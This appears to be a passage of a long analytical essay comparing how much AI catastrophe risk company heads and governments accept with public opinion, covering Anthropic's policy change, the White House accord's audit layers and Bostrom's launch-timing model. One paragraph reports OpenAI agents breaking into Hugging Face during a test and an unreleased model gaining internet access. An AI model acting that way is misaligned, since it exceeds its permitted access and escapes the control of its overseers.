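In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change left Anthropic free to keep up its pace, but removed a protection that outsiders could have held it to. Anthropic would have had little reason to make the change if it expected never to need that freedom, though the change does not show that it has since trained a model without adequate safeguards.

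In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product management, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Axios also reports that Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development that month.

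A company that calls for everyone to pause gives up little until the others agree. The restricted release of Mythos is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. Together with the February change, it suggests that Anthropic will hold back particular capabilities on its own, though it no longer promises to stop alone.

### What leaders have said about the odds

Some of these leaders have said how likely they think disaster is. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Altman gave no number in his remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, which he made in February 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI.

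Musk has come closest to stating a risk tolerance. At the Abundance Summit, a business conference, in March 2024, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20% and said the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Under the break-even rule, someone who goes ahead despite a 20% risk must value success at more than a quarter of the loss from catastrophe. Musk's figure fits the rule better than Amodei's, which did not refer to the end of humanity.

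These figures are at least as high as researchers' estimates. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligence, told the broadcaster TVW that the median AI researcher surveyed by AI Impacts put the chance that the technology "kills us all" at something like 10%. LeCun, by contrast, has argued that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown, and considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

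The companies led by Amodei, Musk and Altman have all trained more capable models since these statements, so the danger did not stop them from developing AI. However, all three statements are years old, and the leaders may have raised or lowered their estimates after the incidents of 2026. It would also be a mistake to treat a remark from a podcast as the number a company uses to decide whether to start a training run.

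### The White House

As of early December 2026, President Trump was still refusing to slow AI down. He does not share the fear that AI could escape human control, and says its development cannot be held back, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* ("Who will keep watch over artificial intelligence?") on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. NDTV reports that he has often said, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

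In place of binding rules, his administration has a voluntary agreement with six companies. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is 308 words long, on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. The law firm's summary in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control:

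- The company monitors its models during training and release, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
- Independent outside auditors check it again.
- A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and sees that the company acts on them.

None of these layers requires a company to delay a model, though they could slow one down if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on a repair. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, said it was no substitute for hard law. For the White House, the accord was a way to get some safety with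 almost no loss of speed. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the message to the companies was to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The accord's signatories now have deadlines. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met them, and the White House announced that each would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the companies meet these deadlines, outsiders will at least be able to check whether they have hired auditors, though that won't show what the auditors are allowed to do about a dangerous model.

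Other parts of the government have become somewhat stricter since the summer. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement under which the government examines advanced models before release. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on October 4, has told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies. An investigation can take up a company's time and money, so it may make the company more cautious about its next release. But the Super Intelligence Force's official purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Baker Botts notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

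Trump's earlier actions most clearly favoured speed over caution. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he repealed an order by President Biden that aimed in part to guard against risks from AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that his administration then cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government. In December 2025 he signed an order intended to block AI regulation by the states. He also ordered easier federal permits for data centres. Sending existing test results to an agency takes a company very little time, so by cancelling that requirement the government gave up information about danger for a small gain in speed. It did so in the same year that Gallup found a large majority in favour of keeping safety rules even if they slowed development.

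Trump might dispute that he traded safety for speed. If he believes the greatest danger is China having better AI, then going faster reduces the risk that matters most to him. His conduct would then fit a low tolerance for risk and an unusual view of where the risk lies.

Congress could change course after the November 2026 elections, which NDTV describes as a sweeping Democratic victory. The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is a bill by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. It has not become law. Ritesh Malik, an investor, told NDTV that he expected tougher oversight but no sweeping new laws before 2029, because the White House still opposed heavy regulation. Praveen Agrawal, a banker, thought capacity already under construction would keep new models coming through 2028 in any case.

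### The states, Europe and China

Illinois and New York have passed their own AI laws despite Trump's opposition to state regulation. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These requirements add some safety but barely slow development, since a company can meet them without delaying a model. Unlike the White House accord, however, they are binding, and in that respect they are closer to what most Americans ask for.

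The European Union has moved the other way and postponed the duties that its AI Act places on "high-risk" systems. The delay lets companies move faster but leaves people less protected in the meantime. However, the high-risk category mostly covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where a faulty system might wrongly deny someone a job or a loan. The postponement is therefore poor evidence that European governments accept a greater chance of catastrophe.

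The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027. The plan promotes faster adoption of AI, which is different from faster development of more capable systems. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI in September 2026 and agreed that safety measures were necessary, according to iDNES.cz. That agreement need not mean slower development, and within days Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

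### Which decision-makers are closest to the public

Among decision-makers, Trump is the furthest from the public on the pace of AI development. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, while he wants it to continue at full speed. He is a little closer to the public on safety, because his administration now asks for audits and incident reports. But these are voluntary commitments, and most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards.

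Judged by their spending, the heads of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are also far from the public in how much risk they accept. Musk's company plans to invest up to $88 billion, although he has put the chance that AI will end humanity as high as 20%. But spending is better evidence of where these leaders are heading than of how much risk they would accept, and Google, Meta and SpaceX have at least agreed to outside audits.

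Altman and Amodei have moved closer to the public's position since the summer. Both called for a slower pace in September, and their companies have held back models or capabilities that they could have sold. The companies gave up weeks of training and part of the use of some products. Most voters want companies to show they can control AI smarter than humans before building it, but OpenAI restarted its training once it was satisfied with its own repairs, before METR and Redwood had verified them.

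## The view that fast development serves everyone now alive

A leader who accepts a high risk of catastrophe may be acting in the public's interest, even against its stated wishes. If advanced AI could cure ageing, ordinary people would gain as many years from it as executives would, and more of them would live to see it if it came soon. Bostrom published a detailed version of this argument in February 2026. He argued that even a large risk can be worth taking, because everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction.

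### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but gradually rising chance of dying each day. The operation could kill them at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient therefore has to compare the risk of surgery with the risk of refusing it. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may help, provided the patient lives that long.

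About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, restore old people to youthful health, and help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. Yudkowsky claims that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

This reply relies on the person-affecting view. Everyone now alive dies in both cases, but if nobody builds superintelligence, their descendants carry on. On the person-affecting view, that difference matters only as far as it affects people who already exist. It could matter more than anything else on what Bostrom calls the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never be born. He left that view for later work. He also posted the paper on the online forum LessWrong, where he told commenters that he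 would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, described earlier, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it, and a successful launch raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. The 40 is roughly worldwide life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For the 1,400, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old after a successful launch. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have a 0.05 to 0.08% chance of dying each year. If that chance stayed at 0.07% as they aged, they would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

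With these figures, the break-even rule gives the limit of 97%. Bostrom also gives a general condition. Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, m₀ the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then worthwhile when

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If the yearly chance of dying is a constant m, life expectancy is 1/m years, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The fraction is the value of people's current lives divided by the value of the lives they would have after a success. If those new lives are very long, the limit depends much more on their length than on their quality; otherwise, it depends on both.

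| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence improved medicine without stopping ageing, people might gain only 20 years, raising their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. A leader who expected only that gain could still raise everyone's life expectancy by going ahead, as long as the risk of death from AI was below 33%. Musk's estimate of 10 or 20% is well below that limit.

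These limits apply to the probability of human extinction. Bostrom adds that people could tolerate a higher chance of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, since such a system might not kill everyone.

### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more research on safety. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the catastrophe probability by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at the old rate. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the probability has fallen to

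(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). The top of the fraction is the extra chance of dying that people bear by waiting. The bottom grows with r, because it is worth waiting for a lower risk if the risk is falling quickly. Without any safety progress, the fraction is 97%, as before. It is about 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year, 19% if it falls by 10%, and 3% if it falls by half.

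Bostrom's tables convert this into waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only if the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it improves very quickly, a short delay is enough.

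In these figures, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life today and 40 expected years about 18, so the possible gain is worth less than twice what is at risk, instead of 35 times as much. He also considers that life after a success may be twice as good as life now, which makes launching more attractive. Finally, he accounts for a form of risk aversion. People may value ten extra years more if they would otherwise live for 30 years than if they would otherwise live for 1,390, which makes them more careful with the life they have. He sets the strength of this effect at a typical value from health economics.

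The limits in the next table follow from his formulas. The waits come from his own tables and apply if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Limit if the choice is now or never | Wait if the risk is 20% | Wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life twice as good | 72% | no wait | 6.7 years |
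| The same, and risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone cuts the 97% limit on acceptable risk by more than half. If the launch adds only 20 years of life, the same discount rate reduces the limit from 33% to about 15%, which is below the upper end of Musk's range. When safety work is slow, with risk starting at 50% and falling by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

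Even with all these adjustments, if the starting risk is 50%, the model's best date comes when the probability of extinction is still about 21%, a risk that would alarm most people.

### Developing fast, then pausing

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so Bostrom also models the years before it is ready. He expects safety research to go slowly during that time, because researchers can only study weaker systems. Once the system exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their research. He therefore assumes that progress will be very fast for a short time, fairly fast for the next year, and then slow again as researchers run out of easier problems.

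In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. After that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. The best plan is to pause once the system is ready, for about nine months if the risk today is 20% and for 1.3 years if it is 50%.

Bostrom's results favour fast development most when people can also shorten the five years before the system is ready. If the risk today is 20%, it would be best to have the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come about four and a half years earlier than on the slower path. On his assumed schedule, the remaining risk would be only slightly higher, about 10% instead of 9%, because most of the useful safety work happens during the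 pause.

Bostrom's plan matches public opinion on the pause but not on what should come before it. Most voters want companies to show that they can control AI smarter than humans before building it, whereas under Bostrom's plan companies would build it first and work on control before releasing it.

His plan depends on safety research speeding up once the system exists. It also depends on the system being safe to keep and study, because in his model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. Two events in 2026 make that assumption doubtful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the company's unreleased research models gained internet access. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, the pause would also be dangerous, and there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

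Someone must also be willing to pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its lead over competitors to pause and take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months, which may be shorter than the pauses his model calls for.

Safety tests would make the pause more useful. Bostrom models tests that can tell a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In one scenario, the tests reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years. In others, they shorten the wait because good results let people launch sooner. He notes that tests are valuable only if decision-makers take the results into account.

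### Richer lives and longer lives

Bostrom's argument is mostly about extra years of life, but economists have asked a similar question about extra wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner tolerates much more total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

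Suppose, as an invented example, that AI doubles everyone's income every seven years and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Running it for another year is then worth the risk only if that year's growth raises the value of people's lives by more than about 1%. If life at today's income has a value of 100 and each doubling of income adds 10, growth is worth the risk for about 30 years, and the total risk over that time is about 26%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), growth is worth the risk for about six years, with a total risk of about 6%.

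In that case, the value of life can't exceed 120, which limits the acceptable total risk to 17%. But if AI also doubled people's remaining lifespans, life could be worth up to 240, and the limit would rise to 58%. Jones and Robert Hall described the underlying pattern in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007). As societies grow richer, extra years of life keep their value while extra consumption quickly becomes less valuable.

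The case for accepting a large risk on the public's behalf is therefore much stronger for AI that extends lives than for AI that mainly raises incomes. A company head who expects great wealth from AI but only modest medical progress cannot use Bostrom's 97% figure to justify going ahead.

### Doubts about the facts

A critic can share Bostrom's values and still doubt his predictions, most obviously about timing. New treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach people all over the world, a point Bostrom himself makes about medicines developed with the help of weaker AI. But even if treatments arrived 20 years after the launch, and about 39% of people now alive died before benefiting, the limit would fall only from 97% to 95%, because the survivors would gain so much.

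Unequal access matters more. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit on acceptable risk would be 77%. That limit makes sense for people who don't know whether they will be in that tenth. People who know they will never receive the treatment would gain no years, so no risk would be worth taking for them. Many Americans may suspect they are in this position, since most respondents to one *Economist* poll doubted that everyone would share in AI's economic gains.

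Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting safer. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence. He also calculates that if people already died as rarely as he expects them to after a successful launch, the best pause for a system that is ready now and has a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. At a lower discount rate, it would rise to 14.9 years. But he gives no probability that such treatments will arrive, so readers who think them likely should want longer delays than most of his tables show.

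His calculation also assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone quickly. People who survived the loss of control over AI could instead live in misery. If a catastrophe meant 40 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, L would double. The 97% limit would fall only to 94%, but the 33% limit for a gain of 20 years would fall to 20%. In each of these disputes, a gain in lifespan outweighs most objections if it is very large but not if it is modest, so much depends on whether superintelligence would stop ageing.

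### Doubts about what counts

Other critics say the model leaves out things people care about. Haggstrom finds it striking that Bostrom considers only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who could live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he showed that on the impersonal view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

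The highest risk a person would accept also depends on how much they value humanity's future. If they value humanity's survival as much as W extra years of their own life, and humanity is certain to survive without superintelligence, their limit is 1,360 / (1,400 + W). If W is 40, so that humanity's survival matters to them as much as the rest of their own life, they would still accept a risk of up to 94%. The limit falls to 10% only if W is about 12,200. If superintelligence adds just 20 years of life, however, a W of 140 is enough to lower the limit to 10%. Moderate concern for the future can therefore lower the limit sharply when the medical benefits are modest, but only very strong concern can do so when life expectancy would rise to 1,400 years.

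The impersonal view does not always favour delay. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity can already build extremely dangerous technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this dangerous period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raised near-term risk.

A commenter on Bostrom's post objected that the same reasoning would have told any earlier generation to gamble everything on a tenuous chance of immortality. The calculation supports this objection. Even if surviving the gamble brought only a 1% chance of a 1,400-year life and otherwise changed nothing, a 25% risk of extinction would be acceptable under the model. Few people would want their ancestors to have taken that bet. Another commenter defended the model by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves,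 their family and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. But people may have fewer children because of money, work or how they want to live, and someone who wants no children can still be horrified by the thought of human extinction.

Existing people also have wishes that the model doesn't count. They may want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue, and the society they live in to make sense to them. Bostrom agrees, but replies that while concern for children favours waiting, concern for elderly parents favours speed, and he suggests in his paper that the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people make sense of the world by explaining things better. He concedes that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the analysis of extinction risk that he postponed. That wish is the largest omission, because anyone who holds it has an interest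 in humanity's survival even on a person-affecting view.

Critics also question how much risk people would accept for a longer life of their own. Haggstrom expects that average people, if asked what chance of death in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Yet his standard setting for risk aversion implies that a person should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of their remaining life, and his most cautious setting implies 36%. Someone who would accept only a 10% chance for the same gain is much more risk-averse, and with the discount rate and better quality of life from the last row of the table above, their limit would be about 18%, not 61%. Bostrom's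 claim that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the picture holds only within the range he tested.

Some people think that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and admits that it would justify much longer delays. He replies that people may say this because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This suggests that even sick and elderly people value staying alive, but the study doesn't show whether they would want to live for centuries.

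In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out what this implies. The simple model gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to the certain death of 97% of humanity, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find a plan to kill 97% of humanity horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the gamble, the commenter argued, because the survivors could carry on. Bostrom answered that going out and killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the results are the same by some measures. He also said that the 97% shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was never meant as an acceptable risk. (One of his own tables has the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".)

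### His limits, and the patient's consent

Bostrom writes that his discussion "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to change the date have other effects. A badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban. Computers could also keep improving during a pause, making AI progress dangerously fast once the pause ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that full-speed development is better. Bostrom also acknowledges that people differ in what they stand to gain, and that old and sick people should generally prefer earlier dates.

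Haggstrom thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom distance himself from a conclusion that the paper invites readers to draw, and he fears that policymakers will take it literally. He worries about decision-makers such as Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade but has since called for a slower pace. When a commenter made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that people might well quote the paper that way and he was not good at keeping to a message.

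The comparison with surgery also raises the problem of consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. He thinks that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. Bostrom answers that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the risks can help whoever decides. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. However, a heart patient can avoid the risks of an operation by refusing it, whereas a person who refuses superintelligence still bears the same risk of extinction as everyone else if a company launches it. Someone could therefore accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still deny that a few company heads have the right to make this decision for everyone.

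## The view that leaders have more to gain than the public

The leaders who decide how fast AI develops may have more to gain from success than the public does. Success could bring them a longer life, more wealth, a place in history, or credit for a national victory. Launching an AI system could therefore be a good bet for them and a bad one for the average citizen, even if everyone agreed about the facts. Similarly, a surgeon who would become rich and famous if a new operation succeeded might recommend it too soon, even to a patient she cared about.

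An AI that killed all of humanity would kill leaders too, however rich they were. In that case leaders and the public stand to lose about the same, so the difference between them must lie mostly in what they stand to gain. In smaller disasters, leaders may have less to lose than other people, because a billionaire could perhaps sit out a pandemic or a long power cut that AI had caused.

### How large the personal gain would have to be

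Anna, from the earlier example, values success at 1 and catastrophe at a loss of 9, so she would accept a risk of up to 10%. Someone with the same loss who would accept a 20% risk, the top of Musk's estimate, must value success at 2.25, and someone who would accept 25%, the top of Amodei's range, must value it at 3. If Anna's 1 already covers the cures and prosperity that everyone might share, a leader's personal gain would have to be worth more to him than all of those shared benefits.

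Leaders' extra personal gain could be much smaller and still explain the gap if ordinary people expect AI to do little for them, as many poll respondents do. A leader who expected the same gain as Anna would accept about nine times as much risk as someone who expected a tenth of that gain, even without an unusual desire for money or fame.

Leaders may also have a motive that doesn't affect their decisions. A company head may want a place in history, for example, but make the same choices he would have made without that wish. The best evidence would come from comparing leaders who have a particular stake with similar leaders who don't, but there are too few heads of AI companies for a good comparison. Researchers can only check whether each stake would favour speed and whether leaders' conduct fits it.

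### A longer life

Bostrom accepts that no single launch date suits everyone. Old people are more likely to die while they wait for a safer system, whereas young people can wait longer.

Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that another year of safety work would cut the risk to 8%. A person who launches now has a 90% chance of surviving the launch. A person who waits has to live through the year first and then has a 92% chance. If d is their chance of dying during the year, waiting gives them better odds when

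(1 − d) × 0.92 > 0.90

which is true when d is below about 2.2%. In round numbers, a 50-year-old American has a 0.5% chance of dying within a year and an 80-year-old has a 5% chance. The 50-year-old should therefore wait and the 80-year-old should not. The yearly chance of dying passes 2.2% at around the age of 70, somewhat earlier for men than for women.

The example leaves out the value of the extra year of ordinary life before the launch. That value is another reason to wait, though a small one if success would bring 1,400 years.

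The next table extends the example to other ages. Its last column shows the results if each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by a tenth.

| Age | Rough yearly chance of dying | A year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts a 10% risk to below | With steady safety progress, launch when the risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25% | 9.8% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 70 | 2% | 8.2% | 17% |
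| 80 | 5% | 5.3% | 34% |

Old people also have fewer years to lose. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 40 years left could accept a risk of death of up to 33%, and someone with eight years left could accept up to 71%.

The same arithmetic works for humanity as a whole, using the yearly chance that humanity dies out from some other cause instead of a person's yearly chance of dying. If that chance is 0.1% and safety work again cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, humanity does best to wait until the risk is about 1%. A 50-year-old who cared only about her own survival would launch at 5%. The simple deployment model from 2021 that treated risks of a few percent as a rational gamble for humanity thus has the uncomfortable consequence that selfish people should accept higher risks. Better safety techniques could then increase the danger. If the risk is 8% and researchers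 publish a method that halves it, the selfish 50-year-old would launch at 4% instead of waiting, although waiting would be better for humanity.

Any 50-year-old citizen who was selfish in this way would have the same threshold, so this kind of selfishness doesn't distinguish leaders from the public. Selfishness may matter more for governments. A government that thought it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and believed that superintelligence would protect it, would launch superintelligence at a risk of about 9%.

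Leaders' ages only partly fit the theory. Trump, who refuses to slow AI development, is 80, while Altman and Amodei, who asked for a slower pace in September, are in their early forties. But both men had been building more capable models for years, and Amodei continued despite his own estimate of the danger. If he cared only about his own lifespan, he should have wanted to wait until the risk was close to 2%, unless he thought waiting would hardly reduce it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is 42, and his company raised its spending plans during 2026.

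The polls don't consistently fit the theory either. If people followed their own chances of survival, the oldest would want AI developed fastest, but some polls find them the most cautious group and others don't. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that people's stated preferences may differ from what is best for their own survival because they have different beliefs about the risk, care about their grandchildren or future generations, misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable. These explanations are plausible, but with so many exceptions the polls can't confirm or refute the theory.

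Concern for grandchildren alone could reverse the result. In the example with risks of 10% and 8%, an 80-year-old who cared about one 20-year-old grandchild as much as about herself would still narrowly prefer to launch, but with two such grandchildren she would wait. Bostrom suggests that young people's concern for their elders cancels this out across the population, but it may not do so for a particular leader.

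Leaders have more to gain from longer lives than citizens of the same age only if the leaders are more certain of getting the treatment. Company heads can reasonably expect to be among the first patients, but Americans without health insurance have good reason to doubt that they would be.

Altman has invested a great deal of his own money in extending healthy life. MIT Technology Review (2023) revealed that he had provided all $180 million of the initial funding for Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to the average healthy lifespan. Fortune (2023) described it as one of the largest investments by an individual in an anti-ageing start-up. Fortune (2025) reported that he also joined the company's later $1 billion funding round, meant to pay for trials of three drugs, including a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

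Altman's investment in Retro is good evidence that he values longer life, and it may also make him money. But it is poor evidence that he hurries AI development in order to live longer, because if Retro's drugs work without superintelligence, he has less need to take risks with superintelligence. Ten extra years are also a modest gain, which would justify at most a 20% risk of death for someone with 40 years left.

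Amodei's reason concerns other people's lives. His father died in 2006 of a disease for which a new treatment raised the recovery rate from 50% to 95% a few years later, as The Decoder recounts. In a 2025 interview published by Big Technology, he said that "my father died because of cures that could have happened a few years [earlier]" and was angry that people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. Nothing he does now can help his father, so this is hardly a selfish stake, and millions of other families share it. Fortune (2025) reports that the loss drives both his urgency about AI and his warnings about its risks. He had the same motive in September 2026, when he asked for a slower pace, so it can't explain both positions by itself.

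Some heads of government have the same hopes. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, an open microphone picked up Xi saying that people might soon live to 150, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). Russian President Vladimir Putin replied that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and even achieve immortality. Both men were 72, To Vima notes. They were talking about transplants and biotechnology, not AI. Troianovski and Buckley, in *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, call the exchange small talk, and it would be rash to use it to explain China's AI policy.

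### Wealth

Founders and main owners get richer if their company pulls ahead in AI, and some can also decide how fast the company develops it. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

Standard economics nevertheless predicts that rich people should be more careful with their lives, because an extra dollar benefits them less and they have a better life to lose. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that life at an average income has a value of 100 and each doubling of income adds 10. Someone with an average income would accept up to a 9% risk of death to double it. Someone about 1,000 times richer has had ten doublings, so their life has a value of 200, and they would accept a risk of just under 5% for another doubling. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the average earner's limit is still 9%,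 but the richer person's falls to about 1 in 12,000.

In 2016, Jones described safety as a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. As Bostrom summarises it, a rich society may therefore do best to hold back economic growth or direct research towards saving lives. By the same reasoning, billionaires should want this sooner than anyone else.

Bostrom also expects the best launch date to be earlier for people who are old, sick, poor or miserable than for people who are satisfied with their lives. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and success would give each of them 60 years at the same quality of life. If that life is twice as good as the first person's present one, the highest risk she should accept is 67%. If the second person's present life is already 1.8 times as good as hers, his limit is only 40%.

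On the prioritarian view, a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the worst-off have the least to lose and are often the least able to wait. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. A rich leader could use this argument to defend hurrying, since he might be taking a risk that is bad for himself but good for the poor.

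However, the poor would have to receive the benefits, and they don't seem to expect to. Rich households are more excited about AI, which fits the suspicion that the gains will go to people who already have money. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Bostrom's reasoning about comfort.

Wealth may still matter to founders in ways that the calculation misses. It treats money as something to spend, but a large shareholding also gives control over a technology that could reshape the world, and influence may lose its appeal more slowly than buying more things does. Founders may also fear losing what they have more than they want to add to it. If a company fell far behind, its founder might drop from 1,000 times the average income to eight times. But if each doubling adds half as much as the last, this would reduce the value of his life by only about 2%, so he should accept a risk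 of death of no more than about 2% to prevent it. Money can explain a limit of 20% only if founders value it very differently from the way economists think people do, as some of them may.

The evidence from leaders themselves is mixed. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which was already moving fast. A direct share of the profits therefore can't have been his reason for moving fast at that time, though he could still gain influence from the company's success. Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz. As the head of an AI company, he is well placed to know how strongly money affects the industry. But Quartz thought the essay also read as a positioning statement, and warning about other people's temptations can help a company's reputation.

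### Legacy

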